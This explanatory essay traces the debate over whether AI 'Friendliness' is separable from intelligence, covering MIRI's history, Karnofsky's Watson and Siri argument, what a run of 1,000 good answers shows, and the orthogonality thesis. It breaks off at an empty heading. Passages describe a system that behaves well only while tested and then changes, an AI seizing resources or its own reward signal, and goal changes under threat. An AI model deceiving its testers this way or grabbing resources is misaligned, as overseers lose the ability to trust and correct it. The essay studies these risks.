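# Whether intelligence and safety are separable in practice: the debate over Friendliness as a distinct research problem

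## What Friendliness meant, and five ways it might be separate from intelligence

At the start of the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, gave the name "Friendly AI" to an advanced AI whose goals lead it to do things that are good for people. Yudkowsky and the nonprofit he founded, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, held that making an AI Friendly was a separate research problem, because a team could learn to build intelligence and still not know how to build Friendliness. Critics replied that the two can't be separated that way in working software. They argued that a program that fails to do what people want is a bad program, so engineers who get good at AI might also get good at Friendliness in the process.

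Most researchers now use "alignment" for much of what Friendliness covered, meaning that a system tries to do what its developers or users intend. "Safety" is broader. It means that a system does not cause serious unintended harm, which depends partly on how people use it. "Capability" means how well a system performs its assigned tasks, as measured by a stated test.

### The Institute and its definitions

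Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, initially to speed up the arrival of AI. By June 2001 he had written a nearly book-length treatment of what could go wrong. The Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and from 2006 ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University and agreed to give up its own name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It chose a deliberately bland new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had told staff they could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan".

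Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI by behaviour, as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covered all such systems, including ones far more intelligent than people. A method therefore did not count as a solution if it worked only while the AI was fairly stupid or only while it believed something false.

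The Institute's later overview, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), described Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the system improves itself. It focused on motivations because engineers might be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do even where they cannot guarantee what will happen. Its example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could have proved by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but an inspection could have shown that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones.

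The change matters for the dispute because motives are harder to check than effects. Anyone can check a system's effects by watching what it does, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of its motives, because a system with other aims might behave well for as long as that suited those aims. Yudkowsky and colleagues raised this possibility. The Institute never settled on one usage, though, and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* went back to calling an AI Friendly if it has a good effect on humanity.

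*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) revised the part of the theory that dealt with what counts as "good". Two years later, Yudkowsky replaced *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) as the standard introduction and asked people to redirect their links to a new book chapter. In a later essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that he could not stand reading his old work. *Creating Friendly AI* is therefore a record of where the idea began, but a poor guide to what the Institute thought by 2010.

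### Seed AI, the sudden jump and the utility function

The Institute studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks. Its writers expected AGI to come through a seed AI, a hypothetical early system that rewrites its own code, gets better at rewriting code as a result, and eventually becomes far more intelligent than humans. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones.

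Estimates of how fast the loop would run were guesses. Yudkowsky and colleagues allowed that the easiest improvements come first and that returns might then diminish. They still expected speed, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck, so that by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had planned for a "hard takeoff" of weeks or hours, which he also thought the most likely course. He defended this planning by comparing it to designing a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic and a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. For Friendliness, engineering caution meant assuming that the AI could not be forcibly constrained and that the first version had to contain no unrecoverable error. Much of the case for starting early rests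 on those assumptions. If ability rose slowly, developers could find and repair faults in weak systems before building strong ones.

The last piece of the early picture is the utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which an agent then tries to make as high as possible. Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each number by how likely the outcome is. For an action *a* it computes

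EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is if it takes the action, and U is the utility function. It then takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky's simplest example in 2001 had this shape: doing A scores 23.75, not doing A scores 8.94, and so the mind does A.

Written this way, intelligence and goals look separable at first glance. An agent becomes more capable by improving P and searching through more actions, while its goals are specified in U. Replacing U changes what the agent works for but not how intelligent it is. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) stated in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that they had this kind of architecture in mind. They distinguished it from the reinforcement learning agents of the day, whose only goal was to collect reward and which might seize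 control of their own reward signal.

The Institute had its own doubts about separating capability from motive. In a draft of the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2006) called the split "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one". He preferred to speak of an optimization process, a system that reliably steers the world into a small set of outcomes, and of the target it steers towards. He gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where he could not predict any of the turns but could predict that they would arrive at the airport.

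### Why Friendliness would not come by default

In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky thought both optimists and pessimists inferred what a superintelligence would do from what it could do, without asking what it would want. He called this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. "It could cure diseases, so it will" and "it could wipe us out, so it will" contain the same error.

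The Institute worried that AIs would be indifferent to people, not that they would hate them. Human survival uses up energy and materials, and a powerful system pursuing almost any other goal would have some use for the same resources. This worry rested on the view that goals and intelligence can vary independently, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. The Institute added that human values are too complicated for a short description to capture. In the FAQ's example, a machine told to maximise human happiness might do so most easily by rewiring people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars.

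Muehlhauser and Helm also suggested that many people expect the opposite because they like intelligence, and so tend to assume it comes with other things they like, such as honesty. Even the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had offered the lower crime rate among people with high IQs as partial evidence that machines might be more moral than humans. Muehlhauser and Helm answered that the statistic reflects human brains and societies, and that AI researchers use "intelligence" to mean only the power to achieve goals in many environments. Their first point is a good one. Their second is partly a matter of definition. Honesty isn't part of intelligence defined that way, but we can't infer from that definition whether the systems engineers actually build will be honest.

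Yudkowsky's 2001 text implies that much of Friendliness would arrive along with intelligence, a concession that both sides later tended to forget. He divided the work into three problems: getting an AI to make particular decisions correctly (content), making it able to learn what Friendliness is (acquisition), and getting it to want to learn (structure). He thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI, and that content and acquisition resembled ordinary AI problems of learning and correcting skills and beliefs. He judged acquisition probably harder than structure, but expected AI researchers to have solved learning in general before any machine was intelligent enough to need Friendliness.

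### How developers make today's models

Developers train a modern language model rather than writing a utility function for it. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each guess, a training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the fragment that came next more probable. The model gets much of its knowledge and skill from this stage, along with an ability to imitate almost any kind of writer, pleasant or not.

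Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers typically start by training it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. They may also reward it for results a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. All of these stages alter the same network, and the goals are not written in any one part of it.

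This is quite different from what the Institute expected. Its early writers expected people to design by hand, and to understand, the goal system that would learn human values. The usual summary, that they wanted to program in a list of moral rules, is wrong. Yudkowsky called theorising about such content worse than useless without a theory of how the AI would acquire it, and the 2010 overview proposed an AI that learns human values by observing people and asking them questions. Yudkowsky compared the early faith in trained neural networks to alchemy. He also described a path to catastrophe in which an AI emerges from an accumulation of working algorithms, built by researchers who have no deep understanding of the whole and only a vague confidence that it will be friendly.

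Yudkowsky now attributes the danger to training. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the danger as strange behaviour that nobody asked for, arising in complex ways from how developers trained the system. It rejects the picture of an AI that misunderstands its instructions.

### The critics

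The people who disputed the Institute's claim held different views, and some were sympathetic to the Institute. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, wrote a glowing endorsement for the front of *Creating Friendly AI* but later rejected the Institute's view that AGI built without a special theory of Friendliness would almost certainly end in disaster. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 to build the recognition of human happiness into machines as their basic value, and defended the idea in a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky in June 2006. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore and the blogger Alexander Kruel doubted that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could misunderstand what its makers meant.

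Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique in 2012. Soares, writing as So8res, cited it after becoming MIRI's director and granted that the old Institute "definitely made some obvious mistakes". On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, to argue about strategy. According to MIRI (2014), he came with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

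### Five senses of "separable"

Much of this debate is hard to follow because "separate" can mean at least five things. A car and its brakes can illustrate the differences between them, where speed represents capability and stopping represents safety.

| Sense | The claim about AI | The same claim about a car |
|---|---|---|
| Logical separability | A system could have high capability without safety. | Somebody could build a fast car with no brakes. |
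| Separability in measurement | Different tests can score capability and safety. | A stopwatch times the run to 100 km/h; a tape measures the stopping distance. |
| Statistical separability | Across the systems actually built, safety does not simply rise and fall with capability. | Top speed alone does not tell a buyer how well a car stops. |
| Separability in design | Developers can add or change safety without rebuilding what makes the system capable. | A mechanic can fit better brakes and leave the engine alone. |
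| Separability in research | Specialists can study safety by their own methods, perhaps before capable systems exist. | Railway engineers had air brakes before anyone sold a motor car. |

One of these claims can be true while another is false, as cars illustrate. A fast car without brakes is possible, but most fast cars on sale stop well because buyers and regulators insist on it. A shopper who looked only at those cars might conclude that speed brings good brakes with it. Whether speed and braking can be measured separately depends on the test. On a racing circuit, a driver with weak brakes has to slow down earlier before each bend, so lap times reflect both engine and brakes, and someone who judged cars by lap times alone would count braking as part of being fast. Whether the two can be designed separately depends on the car. In an electric car, the motor that drives the wheels also slows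 them by running as a generator, so an engineer who changes the motor may change the braking too. Research on brakes can be separate up to a point, since a laboratory can learn a lot about brake pads on a bench, but eventually someone has to try them at full speed.

What the Institute wanted was closer to a car's steering than to its brakes. Brakes are an extra part that works against the engine, and the Institute's writers thought that an AI restrained in this way would treat the restraint as an obstacle and get round it. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the problem was to pick out, from a huge range of possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, rather than to create "an extra conscience module" that holds the AI back from what it prefers.

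This is why the two camps do not divide neatly. The Institute held that Friendliness was separable from intelligence in logic and in research, but not in design. Yudkowsky ended the chapter by urging people to train full-time for Friendly AI years before anyone urgently needed them. Yet he also thought designers should build friendliness in from the start, according to a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes. In the transcript of the 2013 meeting that MIRI (2014) published, he allowed that individual pieces of somebody else's AI might be reusable, but said of the overall architecture that "you probably can't slide FAI on top of that".

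The critics at that meeting thought safety might be easier to detach. Steinhardt described a sliding scale on which more technical safety research lets developers add safety later. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained a vision module built without safety in mind. Both men were defending some separability in design against an organisation known for insisting that Friendliness was a separate problem. Karnofsky's 2012 objection was mainly about measurement. He doubted that people who build and use software have one test for whether it is intelligent and another for whether it does what they want.

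## Karnofsky's argument that software practice does not tell "intelligent" from "Friendly"

By 2012, people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky replied that May with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long post on the discussion site LessWrong, where many of the Institute's supporters gathered. He declined to recommend the Institute and made three main objections to its reasoning. Muehlhauser read a draft and commented that the complaints were generally either correct or wrong for reasons the Institute had not yet explained clearly in writing.

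Karnofsky's first objection was that even an AGI built to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. He imagined a team that had a formal argument for its AGI's Friendliness, asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check it, and then switched the AGI on. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. His second objection was that the Institute had neglected "tool" AI, which shows people its answers and leaves any action to them. His third was that the Institute's scenario depended on many things all turning out a particular way. As part of this objection, he argued that intelligence and Friendliness might not be separate targets.

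### The argument from Watson and Siri

Karnofsky's two examples were IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant. His impression was that Watson's programmers could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. He thought the only way to judge Siri's intelligence was to see how helpful it was.

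Karnofsky concluded that "intelligent" often comes to mean "prone to take actions that seem all-around 'good' to the programmer". If people build AGI the same way, they will call it a success only when its actions seem good to them. Friendliness might then be "naturally and subtly baked in", without a separate theory.

Karnofsky's argument depends on an unstated assumption that the builders of AGI will accept and reject versions of their system much as the builders of Watson did. With that assumption added, the argument is about selection. Programmers try many versions, keep those whose behaviour they like, and fix or discard the rest, so the versions that survive are both capable and well behaved.

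Karnofsky's 2012 claim was about what engineers measure and what they are therefore likely to produce, and he hedged it. He wrote that programmers "often" lack the distinction and that Friendliness "may" come built in. He did not think that an unfriendly superintelligence was impossible. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, when he was helping to run that grant-making organisation, he recalled that his first reaction to the Institute's ideas in 2007 included accepting that there was no particular reason to assume a powerful AI would be friendly.

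### The 90% estimate and the "discrete jump"

Karnofsky put the probability at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. The figure covers every way the Institute's theory might prove unhelpful, so it is not a forecast that AI would be safe. Friendliness might come built in, but specialised AI programs might also become so useful in research that people could redo the Institute's work far better, or they might change the world so much that the old theory no longer fitted it. Karnofsky did not say how much of the 90% he assigned to each possibility.

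He also thought the Institute's work depended heavily on a "discrete jump", a sudden step from specialised programs to a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Computers already surpassed people in some domains, and the list was growing continuously. He knew of no public argument that this gradual growth would end in a jump.

Doubt about the jump greatly strengthens the Watson and Siri argument, since slow growth would give programmers time to correct weak systems. But Karnofsky introduced Watson and Siri to show what might happen even if the jump did occur. The argument is weakest in that case, because programmers who approved of the previous system have learned little about one that is suddenly far more capable.

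The post also seems to contradict itself. Karnofsky thought a carefully designed Friendly AGI would probably be a disaster, yet he also thought Friendliness might arrive without special care. His faith in feedback reconciles the two views. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them, see what goes wrong and adjust. The Institute's AGI would go straight from theory into the world, whereas ordinary software goes through many rounds of testing and repair. His optimism about built-in Friendliness is therefore justified only to the extent that the builders get good feedback.

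### The exchange with Tallinn and Amodei in 2011

Karnofsky had discussed many of these doubts a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and supported the Institute. They spoke by phone in May 2011, with Amodei on the call, and argued by email until late June. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records both the call and the emails.

Tallinn compared work on AI risk to defusing a bomb. Amodei said he understood the case for caution but wondered whether the analogy was right. He found "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" so vague that he thought the concepts most likely "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". There might be no bomb, or it might look different from what people expected, and the steps they associated with defusing it might set it off. He also suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might change everyone's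 opinion of what an intelligent system is within a few years. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb, but said that none of them knew anything about bombs, so they were unlikely to think of anything useful to a bomb squad.

Amodei doubted that the concept of Friendliness applied, which would leave engineers nothing to aim at. Karnofsky argued a year later that Friendliness is real but comes "baked in", so engineers achieve it without aiming at it. Amodei was partly right, because today's trained networks have no separate goal component to certify as Friendly, but their developers still face much the same question under the name of alignment.

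Tallinn replied that he put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared himself to someone with a terminal illness, for whom a doubtful treatment is better than none. He also said that human intelligence had transformed the planet in the last 100,000 years, so the burden of proof was on people who thought the Institute's work could not be useful.

His most relevant answer to the later argument was a line from Bostrom: "When dumb, smarter is safer… however, when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A weak assistant that becomes more intelligent makes fewer mistakes, which is better for its users. If Bostrom is right, the early record will show ability and good behaviour rising together until they separate. That doesn't establish that they ever will separate, but it means the history of Watson and Siri would look the same in either case. This limits what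 anyone can infer from that history, including Kruel, who later based an argument on the trend.

In the emails, Karnofsky wrote a few lines of code to show how he expected an AGI to work. One function would turn the user's request into a utility function, another would predict the result of each possible action, and the program would report the action that scored best. He described the first as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants" and thought only the predictor had to exceed what people and computers could already do. As in his 2012 argument, he treated working out what people want as an ordinary part of a program that functions properly.

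Tallinn said the predictor worried him because he thought a system powerful enough to predict the world might do damage while finding its answers, for example by taking over resources for its calculations. He complained that by defining the program as an AGI, Karnofsky had made the predictor "a rug" under which he could sweep every problem. Karnofsky replied that people predict the consequences of actions without performing them, and that he saw no way for a calculation to start interfering in the world.

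This reflected a disagreement about what to assume by default. Karnofsky said that pretty much all software so far had made predictions and suggestions for people to use, so he expected AGI to do the same until somebody explained why it must be different. Tallinn wanted him to show that the first AGI would almost certainly work this way, that nobody would use it to build one that didn't, and that it would have no side effects. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10% because there were "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence.

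Karnofsky answered that the Institute's scenario seemed to him to be the one with too many conditions. Both men's arithmetic was sound: five independent conditions with an 80% chance each have only a 33% chance of all holding. But as Karnofsky pointed out, anyone can rewrite a prediction as a long list of conditions, so the number of conditions depends partly on who writes it. The 2012 argument relies on past software being a good guide to AGI, and counting conditions can't settle whether it is.

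### Did Watson and Siri have only one test?

Watson's developers measured more than Karnofsky supposed. David Ferrucci led the project, and his slides for *Building Watson* (Ferrucci 2010) present *Jeopardy!* as a way to measure automatic question answering along five dimensions. Contestants compete to buzz in and lose money for wrong answers, so a good player has to be quick and know when to stay silent.

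For comparison, Ferrucci gave figures for human players (Computing Community Consortium, 2011). A typical winner gets to answer 47% of the clues and is right on 90% of those, or about 42% of all clues right and 5% wrong. During his long winning streak, Ken Jennings answered 62% and was right on 92% of those, or about 57% right and 5% wrong. Ferrucci's team cut Watson's time per question from two hours on a single processor to an average of three seconds.

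These measures require only an answer key and a clock, not a programmer's sense of what seems good. Siri's makers could also score parts of it without asking whether it was helpful, since engineers have long graded speech recognition by the share of words it gets wrong. Karnofsky could fairly reply that these tests still measure whether the program does what people want, since people want accuracy and speed. But they measure only a few things that people want from a quiz machine or a transcriber, which is far narrower than "all-around 'good'".

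A story about Watson published eight months after Karnofsky's post is better evidence, and it supports both sides. Lev-Ram (2013) reports in *Teaching IBM’s Watson the meaning of ‘OMG’* that the IBM scientist Eric Brown had tried to teach Watson informal English from the Urban Dictionary, a slang website. Watson could not tell polite language from profanity, and during testing it swore in an answer to a researcher. Brown's 35-person team built a swearing filter and removed the Urban Dictionary from Watson's memory.

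Here extra knowledge made the system's behaviour worse, and the team could see that this fault was different from giving wrong answers. A correct answer with a swear word in it would still be marked correct against an answer key. The team dealt with the problem partly through a separate component. This counts against the claim that Watson's builders had only one standard.

On the other hand, they didn't need a theory of Friendliness. They saw something they disliked during normal testing and removed it, which is the kind of selection Karnofsky's argument relies on. This worked because anyone can recognise a rude answer. The method gives much less protection against faults that programmers cannot recognise or that appear only after testing.

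### Good at a task and good all round

The Institute's reply to the third objection dealt with whether its research would become obsolete and did not discuss Watson or Siri. Commenters on LessWrong did, and pointed out that both systems are narrow. Watson's programmers wanted correct answers to questions, so checking its answers covered nearly everything they cared about. An AGI could act in every area of life, so its builders would have to account correctly for everything people value.

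This is a good reply because it identifies a shift in the argument, from evidence that programmers judge a system by whether it does its task well to a conclusion about systems that do well by people in general. The difference hardly matters for a quiz machine, which can do little besides answer questions. But when a system can do more, doing its assigned task well is a smaller part of behaving well.

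One commenter objected by asking when Google Maps would become a threat to humanity if somebody gradually turned it into a seed AI. Others answered that this would happen once the program was general enough to recognize that changing itself would improve its results. Their answer identifies a danger but leaves open how suddenly it would appear. If developers widen a system a little at a time and test every addition, the gap between what they have tested and what it can do might stay small. The argument therefore depends again on whether there would be a discrete jump, and neither side had much evidence about that in 2012.

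The phrase "good to the programmer" is also a problem, because Friendliness was supposed to mean good for people. In 2011 Karnofsky had agreed with Tallinn that the kind of program he was describing would be "enormously dangerous", since it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and one of them might want to control the world. Such a program would perfectly pass the test he later attributed to Siri. Karnofsky regarded this as a problem of bad users, who would ignore Friendliness research anyway. He may have been right about them, but the example shows that a system can be as helpful as possible to its user and terrible for everyone else.

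A single test can also measure two properties at once. For example, a shop might check a new cashier by counting the till every evening. If the till balances, the shop has evidence that the cashier can add and does not steal. It needs no separate honesty test, even though arithmetic and honesty are different things. If the till is short, the shop can't tell from the total whether the cashier made a mistake or stole. When the cashier handles money that nobody counts, being good at arithmetic won't stop the cashier from stealing. A cashier who gets better at arithmetic may also get better at hiding a theft.

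Karnofsky was right that engineers can use the same test to check whether a system is intelligent and whether it does what people want. But that would support a conclusion about the system, and not just about the test, only if the test covered everything the system was going to do.

### What 1,000 good answers can show

Some simple statistics show how far a test falls short of this, even a good one. Suppose developers put 1,000 queries to a system and it handles all of them well. Let *p* be the share of queries on which it would fail. If the test queries are independent random samples of real use, the chance of seeing no failures is

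(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. At any higher failure rate, a perfect run would happen less than 5% of the time, so the developers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

If the product becomes popular, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in every million uses. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 3,000. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, the developers would need about three million queries in a row without a failure.

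Even this holds only if real use resembles the test. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the developers never thought to include, the test does not measure how the software handles them, and all 10,000 such requests in a million uses could go wrong. Running more of the old queries would not reveal these failures. By 2013 Brown was training Watson to help hospitals with diagnosis, and no number of correct quiz answers could have shown how well it would do there.

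The calculation also relies on accurate checking. A query counts as a success when the person checking it sees nothing wrong, so a convincing mistake passes. A system that behaved well only while it suited its aims, which the Institute had warned about in 2010, would also pass. Such a system might change its behaviour in use because it was no longer being tested.

For a voice assistant, 3,000 failures in a million may be acceptable, because the user can repeat the question. Developers routinely call software successful while it still has faults, then use complaints to improve it. The Institute worried about systems in which one failure might be irreversible. A "successful AGI effort" by the ordinary standard could therefore fall far short of Friendliness. Karnofsky's preference for learning from experience makes sense when early failures are small and visible, but he needed a reason to expect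 that they would be.

Karnofsky was writing in 2012, before there was evidence of how developers test today's much broader products. On the evidence he had, his argument supports the modest conclusion that commercial and practical pressure will push developers to remove the bad behaviour they can see, which may deliver a good part of what the Institute wanted. His argument gives much less reason to expect good behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

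### What Karnofsky took back in 2016

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. The biggest change was in how he understood experts' silence. In 2012 he had assumed that AI researchers had strong but unstated reasons for ignoring the Institute, and he thought the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them.

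After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in the field and found that many had not thought about the subject. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but it got much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem in aligning an AI's values with people's. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of those from AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. By early 2015 he considered the alignment problem a real risk.

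He also became less confident that developers would find tools easier to build than agents, and less insistent that useful work needs quick feedback. He still valued feedback highly, but reading history had convinced him that people sometimes achieve a great deal by reasoning alone.

Karnofsky did not repeat the argument from Watson and Siri in the published summary or in the longer account for Open Philanthropy, and he neither defended nor withdrew it. His new position is in tension with the estimate of over 90% but does not strictly contradict it, since a problem with less than a 10% chance of mattering can still deserve a lot of funding when the stakes are high enough.

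Karnofsky did give up his expectation that AI would be transparent, and this still weakens the argument. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that nearly all useful superhuman programs were closer to "written by humans" than to "written by themselves", and in 2012 he guessed that people would generally be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions. By 2016 he thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made such transparency extremely hard to achieve. Programmers who can read and understand a system have some evidence about how it will behave in situations they have not tested. Without that understanding, they have to rely much more on tests.

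## Whether any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. If he is right, developers who cannot read a system's goals cannot trust it merely because it is highly intelligent. He called this claim the orthogonality thesis, picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which a possible agent could sit at almost any point. His examples included a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and one that wants only to make paperclips.

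The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom added in a footnote that a logically possible combination might still be hard to build. Even people who knew how to build the intelligence might not know how to give it a goal that respects humans.

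Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, went further in *General Purpose Intelligence* and conceded that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He then defended the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He did not try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops.

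### The case for the thesis

The simplest argument comes from Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Planning a bank robbery and planning a rescue both require working out routes and timing and guessing what other people will do. This skill doesn't determine which of the two plans a person will want to carry out. Bostrom also borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man might be excellent at planning either way.

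A second argument uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. This is the expected-utility calculation again, with these weights as the probabilities and reward in place of utility. The procedure is the same whatever the reward is for, and Armstrong pointed out that any measurable goal can supply a reward.

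No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined an AIXI-like agent designing a machine that could run in our universe and would serve the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must claim that, for some goals, even this designer would fail, as would a human society that spent a million years trying.

A weakness of this argument is that a reward is not quite the same as a goal. Petersen (2016) noted in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a machine rewarded when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips may learn to point the camera at photographs of paperclips. AIXI shows that one search method can serve any reward, but not that the resulting agent would pursue what its designers were trying to measure.

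Armstrong's argument from oracles avoids this problem. An oracle here is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if somebody took a given action. Suppose engineers connect one to an AI of human ability with some goal G. The weaker AI asks the oracle about each of its options and takes the one that best achieves G, so the pair acts as a superintelligence with goal G. A superintelligent AI that refused to help with bad goals would block this, but anyone who denies the thesis must claim that nobody could ever build one that answers.

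The third argument concerns whether beliefs can move anyone to act without a desire. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that they cannot. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, and Bostrom didn't want to depend on it. He suggested that a strong enough desire might override any motive supplied by a moral belief, or that an agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs.

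### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accepted that the thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching ends, but objected to its use in the argument that AI might wipe out humanity. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They thought the first premise was about general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes thinking about whether one's goals are good. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

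Müller and Cannon gave the example of a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon asked why it would never also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compared instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier looking for ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But this general changes only her instrumental goal and keeps her final goal of winning the war, as Bostrom would expect of a good planner.

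Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip maximiser could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the maximiser would decide against it.

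An AI can sometimes best serve its current goal by changing it. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser calculates that agreeing will result in more paperclips, so it changes its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, used cases like this to argue against a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. These cases do not refute a weaker version, on which each pairing is possible in some environment.

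Häggström admitted that his argument would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubted that all three are true but could not rule it out. He also acknowledged that his argument is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argued that people who expect a superintelligence to have good goals on these grounds misunderstand what the third claim implies.

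More recently, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, disputed the idea that a rational agent will protect its goals. They concluded that an agent can drop a goal without any failure of instrumental rationality. Suppose that the maximiser stops caring about paperclips at noon. Before noon it was serving its goal, and after noon it no longer has that goal to neglect. A designer could still build a machine that guards its goals in advance. But if their argument is right, intelligence alone does not require a machine to do this, so goals may be less stable than Häggström supposed and might change for the worse as easily as for the better.

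Another response is to redefine intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that intelligence could include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, so that an intelligent machine could object to the aims its designers gave it. On that definition, the orthogonality thesis is false or at least needs rewriting. But people would still have to worry about a machine that planned brilliantly and never questioned its aims, even if they no longer called it intelligent.

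### Goals that develop with the mind

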